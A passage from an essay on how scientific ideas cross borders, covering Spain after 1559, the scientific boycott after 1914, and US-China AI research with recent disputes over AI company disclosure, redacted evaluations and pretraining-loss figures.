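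Bias is a bigger problem than chance in Mokyr's figures. He took his names from the *Dictionary of Scientific Biography*, the *Encyclopedia of Philosophy* and the online Galileo Project database. He warns that the trend in the raw numbers may largely reflect whom the editors chose to include and which records survive. Twentieth-century editors looking for the origins of modern science would naturally choose people who contributed to the work of Galileo or Newton, and could easily have passed over a Spaniard who improved navigation or mining for the crown. The figures also combine Spain with Portugal, which had its own king until 1580 and was not subject to the laws of 1558 and 1559.

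The Iberians in the sample died an average of 992 miles from their birthplace, compared with 317 miles for the whole sample, and almost half died more than 500 miles away. Presumably many of them died in the Spanish and Portuguese empires overseas. Travel there kept Spaniards in touch with a large part of the world, but mostly with places where their own king's censors had authority.

### Scientific books and scholarly contacts

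Cox and Figueroa have a better measure of scientific work, because it does not depend on modern editors' opinions of who was important. They used the Universal Short Title Catalogue to calculate the share of books on science, medicine, mathematics and related subjects in eight regions of Europe for each decade from 1470 to 1700. Spain's share moved much like that of Protestant regions until the 1560s and then fell behind. Across all eight regions, an active inquisition was associated with a share about 3.2 percentage points lower, compared with an average share of 4.8%. They found no clear effect on literature.

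Like other counts from this catalogue, the series is a poor guide to which books crossed a border. If Spanish scholars bought their astronomy in Latin from cheaper foreign presses, Spain's own output would look low even if its readers had plenty of books. A record of book imports could settle this, but the surviving evidence is mostly about what officials seized or failed to seize. In March 1569 the duke of Alba, Philip's governor in the Low Countries, had every bookshop and printing house in Flanders raided on the same day. He reportedly took more heretical books than the Spanish Inquisition did in its whole history. This could mean the Inquisition was bad at finding such books, or that few of them had reached Spain.

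Contacts among scholars inside Spain also declined. Cox and Figueroa used the biographies of 411 Spanish authors to record, for each year, whether each author had a close teacher or pupil, a collaborator or an intellectual circle. The share with such contacts fell by roughly half around 1559. When they estimated the date of the sharpest break from the data, they got 1561 for these contacts, but 1553 for university attendance and 1591 for entry into scientific careers. Only the first date is close to that of the new laws.

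### Isolation or a leaky border?

Navarro Brotóns and Eamon, in *Spain and the Scientific Revolution*, trace much of the argument over Spain's isolation to the Frenchman Nicolas Masson de Morvilliers, who asked in an eighteenth-century encyclopaedia what Europe owed to Spain. In 1956 the historian Claudio Sánchez-Albornoz wrote that Philip had built walls around the country and shut educated Spaniards in a kind of prison. García Belmar and Bertomeu Sánchez summarise the traditional view that Spain scarcely took part in the Scientific Revolution, and that eighteenth-century governments tried to catch up by paying for young people to study abroad.

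Kamen and other revisionists think this picture owes too much to anti-Catholic prejudice. Kamen argues that the Inquisition could not enforce its book bans. Ugo Baldini and Leen Spruit add that it never commented on most scientific theories and gave most of the scientists it tried fairly mild punishments, although they accept that it created a climate of intimidation. Mokyr names Spain as a place where suppression worked, but writes in the same paper that smuggling made lists of banned books essentially meaningless.

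The two sides are partly talking about different ways that foreign ideas reached Spain. Kamen's doubts are about books, while his own count of scientific authors is among the best evidence that travel to foreign universities collapsed. A scientist in Salamanca around 1600 could probably get most of the foreign books he wanted, but he was much less likely than scientists of his grandfather's generation to have studied with their authors.

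### Other causes of the decline

Economic decline is a poor explanation for changes that began around 1560, because the studies that Cox and Figueroa cite date Spain's decline to about 1650. Spanish literature and painting also flourished between those dates. Poverty may well have prolonged the weakness of Spanish science, though, and persecution could have contributed to that poverty. Drelichman, Vidal and Voth (2022) studied the Inquisition's long-run effects on the economy, education and trust, and found that trust is still lower today in places where the Inquisition was most active.

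The Inquisition is a stronger rival explanation, because it could have damaged science even without restrictions at the border. Descendants of Jewish converts were over-represented in several sciences, and other scholars had good reason to avoid them once the number of trials rose. Cox and Figueroa attribute much of the damage to this kind of caution. But the travel ban, the longer list of forbidden books and the surge in trials came at about the same time, so they cannot separate the effects using their Spanish data.

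Comparisons between Spain and other regions give conflicting results. In Cox and Figueroa's data, Spain's scientific printing fell by about as much as that of other regions with active inquisitions, which suggests that its border laws added little. Mokyr's sample includes 37 Italians born in 1500–1550 and 23 born a century later, while the number of Iberians fell more steeply, from 16 to 4. But Italian scholars had advantages besides an easier border, since Italy had more universities and was divided into several states. Leitão (2020), in *Inquisition and science*, considers research on the subject still at an early stage.

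### What reached Spanish readers

Spain is poor evidence for the strong claim that dissent would not have survived without channels. Ideas that Philip banned were safe in Geneva or London whatever he did at his own border. The best test would be Spain's own Protestants, but the authorities were burning them while closing the channels, so nobody can say whether isolation alone would have ended their movement.

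The case is more useful for the weak claim, and the fact that some books crossed the border does not count against it. In the earlier example, each of ten states permits an idea with probability 0.2. Suppose the reader's own state bans it. If the idea has an even chance of reaching her from each of the other nine states that permits it, her chance of access is 1 − 0.9^9, or about 0.61. If it gets through only one time in ten, her chance is 1 − 0.98^9, or about 0.17. A nobleman with a licence and a good bookseller may have had a chance close to 0.61, while a village schoolteacher who read only Spanish probably had a chance well below 0.17.

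## The break between scientific communities after 1914

In 1914 the great powers cut themselves off from each other, and many scientists approved. Philip II had tried to close the border of only one kingdom, while the rest of Europe went on exchanging books and students. Mokyr, with 1914 in mind, warned in 2025 that rivalry can end in war. The First World War left several strong rival powers in place but broke most of the channels between the Allies (Britain, France, later the United States, and others) and the Central Powers (Germany, Austria-Hungary, the Ottoman Empire and Bulgaria).

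Scientists had grown used to much better connections than Oldenburg had. The leading nations had founded an international association of academies in 1899, and the Royal Society coordinated a catalogue that listed the title of almost every scientific paper, with tables of contents in four languages, but the catalogue stopped after 1914.

### The manifesto and the mail

In October 1914, 93 German intellectuals published an appeal to the civilised world. They denied that Germany had caused the war and defended the army's conduct in Belgium, where troops had killed civilians and destroyed the university library at Leuven. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) counts 14 Nobel laureates in science among the signatories. Two weeks later, 3,000 university teachers endorsed a declaration that Europe's culture depended on a German victory. The British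 chemist William Ramsay replied in *Nature* that German scientists wanted world supremacy for their race, and he already proposed restricting them after the war. According to *Nationalism and internationalism in science* (2010), several physicists declared in 1915 that they would not resume scientific relations with England for the foreseeable future.

Journals also stopped arriving on time. Harvard librarians stamped each issue with the date it arrived, so Iaria and his co-authors could work out how long delivery had taken.

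| Journal | Delay before the war | Delay in 1917 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Zeitschrift für Analytische Chemie* (German) | 26 days | about 500 days | about 150 days in 1919, 100 in 1921–1923, almost normal by 1927 |
| *Comptes Rendus* (French) | 21 days | about 45 days | 57 days in 1919, normal after 1921 |
| *Nature* (British) | 10 days | 27 days | about 19 days by 1921 |

Disruption at German publishers explains only a little of this. During the war, another German journal, the *Annalen der Physik*, also reached the University of Heidelberg late, but the delay grew far less there than at Harvard. Harvard had one of the richest university libraries in the world, so scientists elsewhere probably waited longer.

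### The boycott

Between October 1918 and July 1919, delegates from twelve Allied nations met in London, Paris and Brussels and set up the International Research Council to run international science. Robert Fox, in *The International Research Council and Its Unions, 1919-1931*, describes its guiding principle as the exclusion of the defeated powers. The Council kept their scientists out of congresses and forbade the use of German. The French mathematician Emile Picard argued especially forcefully for this policy.

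This time scholars themselves did the excluding, and for a few years they coordinated it successfully, which popes and kings had failed to do. They excluded people by nationality, so the boycott applied to Germans who had opposed the war as well as to those who had signed the manifesto.

Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918. After the war, organisers barred Germans from every international congress in 1919, about 85% in 1920, about 60% in 1921 and 1922, and about half in 1924 and 1925. Germany sent 70 delegates to the International Congress of Mathematicians in 1912, but none to Strasbourg in 1920 or Toronto in 1924. The organisers had moved the 1920 congress from Stockholm to Strasbourg, a city France had just taken back from Germany.

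The organisers of the small Solvay conferences in Brussels, where the leading physicists met, followed the same policy. Nine of the 31 participants in 1913 came from the Central Powers, but none did in 1921 or 1924. They made an exception for Albert Einstein, then a professor in Berlin, and invited him both times. He declined in 1921 for personal reasons and in 1924 because the organisers had invited none of his German colleagues. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr apparently stayed away for much the same reason, according to *Quantum Theory at the Crossroads*.

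The boycott weakened from within. In July 1919 the Council had invited neutral countries to join, and several of them disliked the ban. In 1922 the Allied majority voted down a proposal by neutral countries to admit the Central Powers, but by the following year many American chemists also wanted the Germans back. The Locarno agreements of 1925 began to reconcile France and Germany. On 29 June 1926 an extraordinary assembly invited Austria, Bulgaria, Germany and Hungary to join, according to a note to the statutes in the International Research Council's *International de Recherches Council* (1928).

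The German academies declined to join the Council. German scientists went to the congresses anyway, and the German mathematicians got a standing ovation at Bologna in 1928. In 1931 a looser federation of scientific unions replaced the Council, which had lost most of its authority.

### What scientists stopped citing

Iaria and his co-authors used this break to measure what happens when scientists lose access to foreign work. They took the names, fields and universities of the world's professors from the directory *Minerva*, which listed 36,777 of them in 1914. They combined these records with papers from 160 leading journals between 1900 and 1930, Nobel Prize nominations, and the text of more than 2.5 million American patents. The analysis covers medicine, biology, chemistry, physics and mathematics.

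Iaria and colleagues examined 35,126 papers and sorted their references to research from the previous five years into work from the author's own country, from other countries on the same side, and from the enemy side. After 1914 the enemy share fell by 0.22 relative to the home share, which they describe as a decline of about 85%.

That percentage is easy to misread because it measures a change in the gap between the enemy and home shares, not in the enemy share alone. The three shares add up to one, so replacing an enemy reference with one from home lowers the enemy share and raises the home share by the same amount, which changes the gap by twice that amount. The same method gives a decline of 131% for citations to the top 1% of research, which would be impossible for a single share.

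The shares themselves can be calculated from the yearly estimates. Before the war, the enemy share was about 0.35 below the home share, *h*, and the share from the same side was about 0.47 below it. The three shares sum to 1, so *h* + (*h* − 0.35) + (*h* − 0.47) = 1, which gives an *h* of about 0.61. Around the end of the war, the gaps were 0.71 and 0.64, which gives an *h* of about 0.78.

| Period | Own country | Other countries on the same side | Enemy side |
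|---|---|---|---|
| Before the war | 61% | 14% | 26% |
| End of the war and early boycott | 78% | 14% | 7% |

By this calculation, the share of references to enemy research fell by about 70% at its lowest point. Scientists instead cited more work from their own country, but hardly any more from their allies.

Scientists went on citing enemy research from before the war about as much as ever, which is fairly good evidence that they failed to cite newer enemy research because they didn't know about it, rather than out of spite. A scientist acting out of spite would presumably have dropped the older work too, though a physicist who could ignore a new German paper might have found it awkward to leave out a standard result from 1905. Excluding chemists from the analysis, whose work on poison gas had made them especially hated, changed the results little.

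The two sides also began to work on different topics. Iaria and colleagues compared paper titles using a method that treats words as related if they tend to appear in similar contexts, so a title about a "manifold" counts as close to one about "topology". After 1914, similarity to papers from enemy countries fell by 0.47 standard deviations relative to similarity to papers from the home country. Papers from neutral countries showed no such change and did not cite foreign work any less.

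Someone who values variety might welcome this result, because the two isolated communities explored a wider range of questions than one connected community would have. But each side had fewer chances to learn from the other's work or criticize it.

### Biochemists and biologists

To test whether the isolation did any harm, the economists compared fields that had depended on enemy research with fields that had not. Before the war, 32% of American biochemists' references to frontier research (the most highly cited work) were to work from the enemy side, mostly from Germany, compared with only 6% for American biologists. Both groups lived through the same war in the same country, so if access to German research mattered, the biochemists should have fallen behind the biologists.

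The comparison covers 8,734 scientists who had university posts by 1914 and follows them from 1905 to 1930. In simplified form, the model for each scientist's output in a given year is

output = *aEP* + *bFP* + the scientist's usual output + the general level that year + other terms

where *E* is the field's prewar reliance on frontier research from the enemy side, *F* is its reliance on frontier research from friendly countries, and *P* is 1 after 1914 and 0 before. A negative *a* means that scientists who had relied on enemy research lost ground to those who had relied on research from home.

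| Measure | Implied change for American biochemists, relative to American biologists |
|---|---|
| Papers in leading journals | 0.15 fewer a year, a fall of 33% |
| Yearly chance of publishing a paper worthy of a Nobel nomination | 0.001 lower, about equal to the entire prewar chance |
| New scientific words introduced in titles | 0.07 standard deviations fewer |
| Use of those new words in later patents | 0.05 standard deviations less |

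Italian physicists had relied on enemy research more than almost anyone else. The estimates imply that they published 55% fewer papers than they would have in a field that used only frontier research from home. The Nobel result is less precise because it depends on only 234 nominees. It does not show that major discoveries in these fields stopped entirely.

Scientists who had relied on friendly foreign countries lost about half as much, but that estimate is too uncertain to rule out no loss. The most productive scientists lost far more papers than the others, but a smaller share of their earlier output.

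Iaria and colleagues also conclude that losing the top 1% of research did at least twice as much damage as losing the top 3%, which is true for a given share of references. But only about 1.3% of scientists' references were to top 1% research from the enemy side, compared with 2.9% to the top 3%, so the total loss for a typical field is about the same under either definition of top research.

The fields that had relied on enemy research had not recovered by 1930, three years after German journals were again reaching Harvard almost as fast as before the war. The lost years may have done lasting damage to careers, or something else may have changed in those fields.

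### Stronger evidence, but not about dissent

The evidence for cause and effect is much stronger here than it was for Latin or Spain's border laws. The First World War began suddenly, for reasons unrelated to biochemistry, and it affected some fields much more than others within the same country. Before 1914 the fields that relied on enemy research had been improving relative to the rest, so their later decline did not continue an older trend.

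The economists also checked whether the war itself could explain the results. The decline remained after they allowed for combat and deaths in each country, and after they removed chemists. They matched more than 6,500 obituaries to their list of scientists and found that those who had relied on foreign research were no more likely to die during the war. The same decline appears within the United States, where there was no fighting, although the evidence is weaker with only 11 fields. A remaining difficulty is that laboratories that depended on German papers may well have depended on German instruments and chemicals, and the war interrupted those supplies too.

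The study's main limitation for the argument about fragmentation is that it measures scientific output, which is little evidence of whether dissent survived. An American biochemist who could not get German journals was not being punished for his opinions, and a country could publish plenty of chemistry while imprisoning its pacifists. The study does give some support to the weak claim, that ideas can survive locally but have little influence without channels to spread them. Most of the German papers that went unread in Britain and America were uncontroversial, and condemned ideas would hardly have spread more easily.

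### Through the Netherlands

Einstein's general theory of relativity, published in Berlin in 1915, is the closest example here of a dissenter's idea. Einstein was one of only four people who signed a call for European unity written in reply to the 1914 manifesto. According to van Besouw and van Dongen's *The reception of relativity in the Netherlands* (2013), some of relativity's opponents in Germany attacked it because Einstein was a pacifist, a democrat and a Jew. In Belgium, the problem was that he was German. *The Local versus the Global in the History of Relativity* (2020) describes his nationality as a major factor in how Belgians saw him after the war.

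Willem de Sitter, an astronomer in neutral Holland, sent Einstein's paper on general relativity to Arthur Eddington, the secretary of the Royal Astronomical Society in London. Earman and Glymour (1980) report that no other copy reached England during the war. Eddington then arranged for de Sitter to explain the theory in a series of articles in the Society's journal.

In 1919 British astronomers photographed an eclipse and confirmed Einstein's prediction that the sun bends starlight. The Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz telegraphed the early results to Einstein because direct communication between England and Germany was still practically impossible, according to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *Telegram from Hendrik A. Lorentz to Albert Einstein* (2010). Letters to Einstein from de Sitter and Eddington (1919) show that even an English publisher who wanted to translate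 his work had approached de Sitter. Eddington (1919) called the eclipse result the best possible thing for scientific relations between England and Germany. He expected the official reunion to be slow, but thought it mattered more that scientists were becoming reasonable again.

The Dutch continued to bring scientists from both sides together after the war. Einstein became a special professor at Leiden in 1920, after a delay because officials had confused him with Carl Einstein, a communist art critic. That October he discussed physics there with two Frenchmen, Paul Langevin and Pierre Weiss. In June 1922 the chemist Ernst Cohen invited about forty colleagues from both sides to Utrecht. He welcomed them in Latin before going on to French, German and English, according to *Nuclei in a supersaturated solution* (Smit, 2014). French and Belgian chemists boycotted the meeting, but three years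 later the international chemists' union unanimously elected Cohen its president, according to Smit's *Ernst Cohen and the challenge of a truly international union*.

The Dutch had argued for years that they were suited to mediate. Somsen, in *Committing to internationalism*, quotes the physician Pieter Eijkman, who wrote before the war that the best mediators were nations "great in intellectual power, yet small in brute force". Eijkman thought the Dutch had an advantage over the Belgians because few foreigners spoke Dutch, while the Belgians used the language of a great power. Latin had a similar advantage over French because it did not belong to a great power. Somsen adds that these scientists made a political choice, partly out of national pride, and that science does not become international by itself.

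Before 1914, a British physicist could follow German work through journals, conferences, visits and letters. If each of these four routes had an independent 50% chance of surviving a war, the probability that at least one survived would be 1 − 0.5^4, or about 0.94. If the four could only survive or close together, it would be 0.5. The direct routes between enemies were close to the second case. The route through Holland stayed open because it depended on a neutral government.

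Neutral scientists kept up with foreign research, but very little of it passed through them to the other side, and citations between the two sides still collapsed. The spread of relativity to England also depended on finding a willing reader there. BBC's *The man who made Einstein world-famous* calls Einstein very lucky that de Sitter's letter went to Eddington, who could follow the mathematics and, as a pacifist, was one of the few British scientists prepared to think about German science at all.

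## AI research and researchers between the United States and China

The United States and China are rivals but not at war, and a student in Beijing can read a new machine-learning paper from California on the day it goes online. Most AI researchers post preprints, which are papers that no journal has reviewed yet, and many post their code as well. They also meet at a few large annual conferences, write papers together and take jobs in each other's countries. English is their shared language, as Latin was in the Republic of Letters, but the arrangement is less fair because English is the Americans' own language. Chinese researchers routinely read and publish in English, while few American researchers can read Chinese.

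### Joint papers and careers

According to Stanford University's AI Index, American and Chinese researchers wrote about four times as many AI papers together in 2021 as in 2010, but the number grew by only 2.1% from 2020 to 2021. Wired magazine later counted such papers at NeurIPS, one of the field's most prestigious conferences. In 2025, 141 of 5,290 papers (2.7%) had authors from both American and Chinese institutions, compared with 134 of 4,497 (3.0%) in 2024. These counts are approximate because Wired used an AI coding tool to go through the papers.

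The number of joint papers understates how much American and Chinese researchers use each other's ideas, because they can draw on foreign work without a foreign co-author. Counting references to foreign work, as Iaria and colleagues did for the years around 1914, would measure this better.

People also carry practical knowledge that papers leave out. MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, looked up where researchers who had published at NeurIPS earned their undergraduate degrees and where they worked. It treated these researchers as roughly the top fifth of the field.

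| Share of authors | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | 47% |
| First degree from the United States | 20% | 18% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% |

These shares imply that at least 40% of the Chinese-trained authors in 2022 were working abroad. Even if everyone working in China had taken a first degree there, they would account for only 28 of the 47 percentage points. The same calculation for 2019 gives at least 62%.

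Most Chinese AI researchers who had already moved to the United States stayed there. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace reported in 2025 that 87 of 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked in the United States in 2019 were still doing research there. But a strong Chinese laboratory no longer needs many people with foreign experience. Stanford's Hoover Institution found in the same year that more than half of the researchers at DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI companies, had studied and worked only in China.

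Some researchers return to China. Yao Shunyu, who took his doctorate at Princeton and then worked at OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, became Tencent's chief AI scientist in December 2025. The larger change is probably among young researchers. Someone who came to California ten years ago still has classmates in Beijing to write to, but a smaller share of today's graduates will have friends in the other country.

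### Visas, passports and conference rules

American policy on Chinese students has been erratic. A 2020 proclamation barred graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that Washington believed were helping the Chinese military. In May 2025 the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields. In August President Trump said 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome. The next month he put a $100,000 fee on new applications for the H-1B visa, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners. The order was to last a year unless he extended it. China created a visa for young foreign scientists and engineers that does not require a job offer.

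China's restrictions fall more on its own experts. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers not to visit the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand over their passports. Philip II kept Castilians at home because of what they might learn abroad, but China's officials seem to worry more about what their experts might give away.

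In 2019 the IEEE, an international engineering association based in New York, barred employees of the Chinese company Huawei from reviewing papers because of American sanctions, then reversed the decision within days. In March 2026 the organisers of the NeurIPS conference announced that they could not provide services such as peer review to organisations under American sanctions, but the database they linked to also covered many companies under narrower restrictions. The China Association for Science and Technology responded that it would stop paying for scholars to attend. The organisers then blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers and limited the rule to a much shorter list. Chinese researchers supply so many of the conference's papers that it would struggle without them, which gave them far more leverage than German scientists had in 1919.

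In December 2024 the United States and China renewed their science and technology agreement, first signed in 1979, for five years, but limited it to basic research and excluded emerging technologies such as AI.

American research-security measures also affect scientists already in the country. Between 2018 and 2022 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that led to several failed prosecutions of academics. In a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, published in 2023, 42% said they were afraid to conduct research and 61% had thought about leaving the country. The sample may overrepresent people with a grievance. The scientists' caution resembles Oldenburg's after his release from the Tower. But governments do have real theft to guard against. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google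 engineer of stealing AI secrets to benefit China.

### What the companies publish

The channels matter less if the most important work is never shared through them. In 2017 eight Google researchers published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, a neural network that learns how much each word in a text bears on the others. The paper gave the equations, the size of each layer, the training schedule and the training time for the largest model, which was three and a half days on eight chips. Google also released code. The leading language models of both countries derive from that design.

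OpenAI disclosed the size of GPT-3 in 2020, but its March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told The Verge that sharing so much in earlier years had been a mistake. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google's AI division had started to hold back some papers on generative AI for six months.

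Several Chinese companies continued to publish details of their models. DeepSeek's December 2024 report on its V3 model gave the number of parameters (671 billion, of which 37 billion are active at a time), the amount of training text and the computing time. DeepSeek also released V3 as an open-weight model, but did not publish the training data. ByteDance, another Chinese company, has kept its main models closed.

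DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that publishing earned a company respect and helped it attract talented people. Members of the Republic of Letters would have recognised this motive. But Chinese companies might become more secretive as they catch up, because a company that is behind gives away less by publishing than the leader does.

In 2026 American companies have published a good deal about what their models can do and discover, but much less about how they build them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that outsiders cannot see inside these companies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, therefore reported how much of its research AI now performs, how well it oversees its AI agents and how it divides up its computing power. These figures help the public judge how fast the field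 is moving, but would teach a rival little about training a better model.

### The redacted evidence at Anthropic

AI companies can also inform the public by giving a few outsiders access. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR supplied the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data. It took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

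METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. The estimate rests partly on an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the multiple was 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

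METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". It had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and METR had the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. METR also listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

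METR's report is much more useful than one with undisclosed cuts because METR stated what was missing. Readers still have to take its word for the rest, which again raises Hodgson's question about how people decide whom to believe. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite unsure how to read it. Additional critics would help most with ambiguous evidence like this, but only a handful of people could examine it.

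According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version of Anthropic's August risk report said AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2. The central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. The public statement was not plainly false, but it would have given readers a different impression from the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of that July were low, but also thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold.

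Anthropic had reasons besides profit to redact the report. If the evidence includes methods that make AI research faster, publishing it would help every competitor, including those that take fewer precautions, and could make the race more dangerous. But Anthropic's explanation would apply equally to an ordinary trade secret, and outsiders cannot tell which kind of information was removed. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that Congress subpoena the company and read the full version, which would extend access only to American legislators.

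### The cryptography disclosures

The argument for secrecy is stronger when research could be used as a weapon. In July 2026 Anthropic was still publishing attacks on encryption that its models had found. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes one attack on HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, and another on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought the timing could not have been better, because the world was choosing new encryption methods and attacks on the candidates would show which ones deserved confidence.

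Outsiders could also check these results, though the HAWK attack was easier to check than the AES result. The attack ran in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code could see whether it worked. The AES result was a subtler gain in speed. A computer can check a formal proof of such a gain, but Green's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) points out that a human expert may still have to judge whether the theorem means what everyone thinks it means.

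The weaknesses disclosed in December were different because they affect encryption that people are using. On 2 December the American government announced that AI companies had reported discoveries about some current cryptography. Three federal bodies jointly said they saw no immediate and widespread threat, but one of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), separately called the discoveries a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. They may well be compatible, since a weakness that does no harm this month could still expose secrets that must be kept for years, but outsiders had no way to find out.

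Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The weaknesses do not affect the new post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers. The companies named no vulnerable algorithm, restricted access to the findings, and said they were not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

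This secrecy is easy to defend because banks and governments cannot replace their encryption overnight. A published attack could not be withdrawn, and it would be available at once to criminals and to every intelligence service that has been storing other people's messages. Security researchers commonly report a flaw first to whoever can fix it, then usually publish once there has been time for a repair. The joint statement sets no date for publication. A natural time would be after the first half of 2027, when both companies expect to have moved their own systems to the new standards.

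Shafi Goldwasser of MIT, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure of this kind but objects to slowing the research itself. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that cryptography became strong through decades of open attack and review, and that a slowdown would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which gives her a commercial interest in the subject.

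The companies cite Goldwasser in support of continuing their research, but she also wrote that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within national borders or a few laboratories. This limits what the companies can achieve through secrecy. Their own account supports her point, since two teams working separately found weaknesses within a few months, although the companies do not say in their statement whether these were the same weaknesses. A third team in another country could presumably do the same. Restricting access probably does little more than allow time for repairs.

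The time is also shared unevenly. The joint statement mentions consultation only with the American government, although banks in Frankfurt and Shanghai may depend on the same mathematics. Foreign banks can also adopt the new standards, which are public, but they have to decide how urgently to do so without seeing the evidence.

Oldenburg's record of discoveries in cipher suggests a partial remedy. A company can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of a document, which reveals nothing about the contents but can later prove that the document existed when the fingerprint was published. This would establish who found a weakness first and, eventually, how long the public had waited to hear of it. It would not show that the attack works. If the attack is practical, the company could demonstrate it by solving a challenge set by independent cryptographers, such as recovering a secret key, and returning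 only the answer. But the company would have to tell at least those cryptographers which algorithm is vulnerable, and experts would still have to read the argument for a theoretical weakness that nobody can yet exploit.

### A public argument about pretraining loss

A fortnight before the joint statement, OpenAI had published figures of a kind that AI companies usually keep to themselves. They concern pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. After each piece of text, or token, the model assigns a probability to every possible next one. If *p₁*, *p₂*, …, *pₙ* are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, its loss is

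*L* = −(ln *p₁* + ln *p₂* + … + ln *pₙ*) / *n*

and its perplexity is *e*^*L*. A model that always gave the right token a one-in-four chance would have a perplexity of 4. Lower is better.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the logarithm of perplexity for 13 models, measured on code from the company's codebase. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) admits that this gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but thinks the need for shared safety measures matters more. He proposes that companies adopt common limits based partly on this measure and cross each one only when they are good enough at understanding and monitoring their models.

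Within two days of the figures' release, the outside researchers Cotra and Denain (2026) had fitted two straight lines to them for METR, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. If these are natural logarithms, the annual fall in perplexity itself rose from about 2% to about 14%. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that OpenAI's method of measurement had produced the shape of the curve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this, but points out that scores are hard to compare between models that split text into tokens differently. He also complains that the measure leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining, and calls on Anthropic and Google to publish their own figures.

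On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, thanked Pachocki, published Anthropic's curve and criticized the proposal. Kaplan (2026) argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning. In that later stage of training, models learn from rewards for completing tasks, so a company that had reached the limit on pretraining could keep making its model more capable.

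This exchange took twelve days, and anyone in Beijing or Berlin could read it. It is much closer to the criticism between neighbours that Hume recommended than anything in the METR or cryptography cases. Pachocki presented evidence even though doing so did his company some harm, independent critics found problems with it, and a rival replied with evidence of its own. They could do this because the figures measure how well the models predict text without revealing how to build them.

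The exchange also suggests that companies have some choice about what counts as too sensitive to publish. Before Kaplan's article, Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, suspected that the redacted parts of METR's report contained Anthropic's equivalent of OpenAI's figures, though he had no inside information. If he was right, Anthropic withheld this kind of number in November but published one in December, after a competitor had done so. Competition, which usually gives companies a reason to keep secrets, may have encouraged Anthropic to publish.

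### Technical secrets and dissent

Nearly all of this concerns technical knowledge. Nobody condemned a training method as heresy, and Anthropic did not redact METR's report to suppress an opinion. Thousands of papers on image recognition have passed between the two countries because neither government objects. This does not show that a Chinese critic of the Communist Party could publish through the same conferences, or find readers in China if he did.

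Some dissenters inside AI companies have left to join a rival. Jan Leike, who led safety research at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024, accused the company of putting products ahead of safety and joined Anthropic within weeks. He was in much less danger than Christian Wolff had been, and both companies were in the United States. A DeepSeek researcher with a similar complaint might have to get his passport returned before he could take a job in California.

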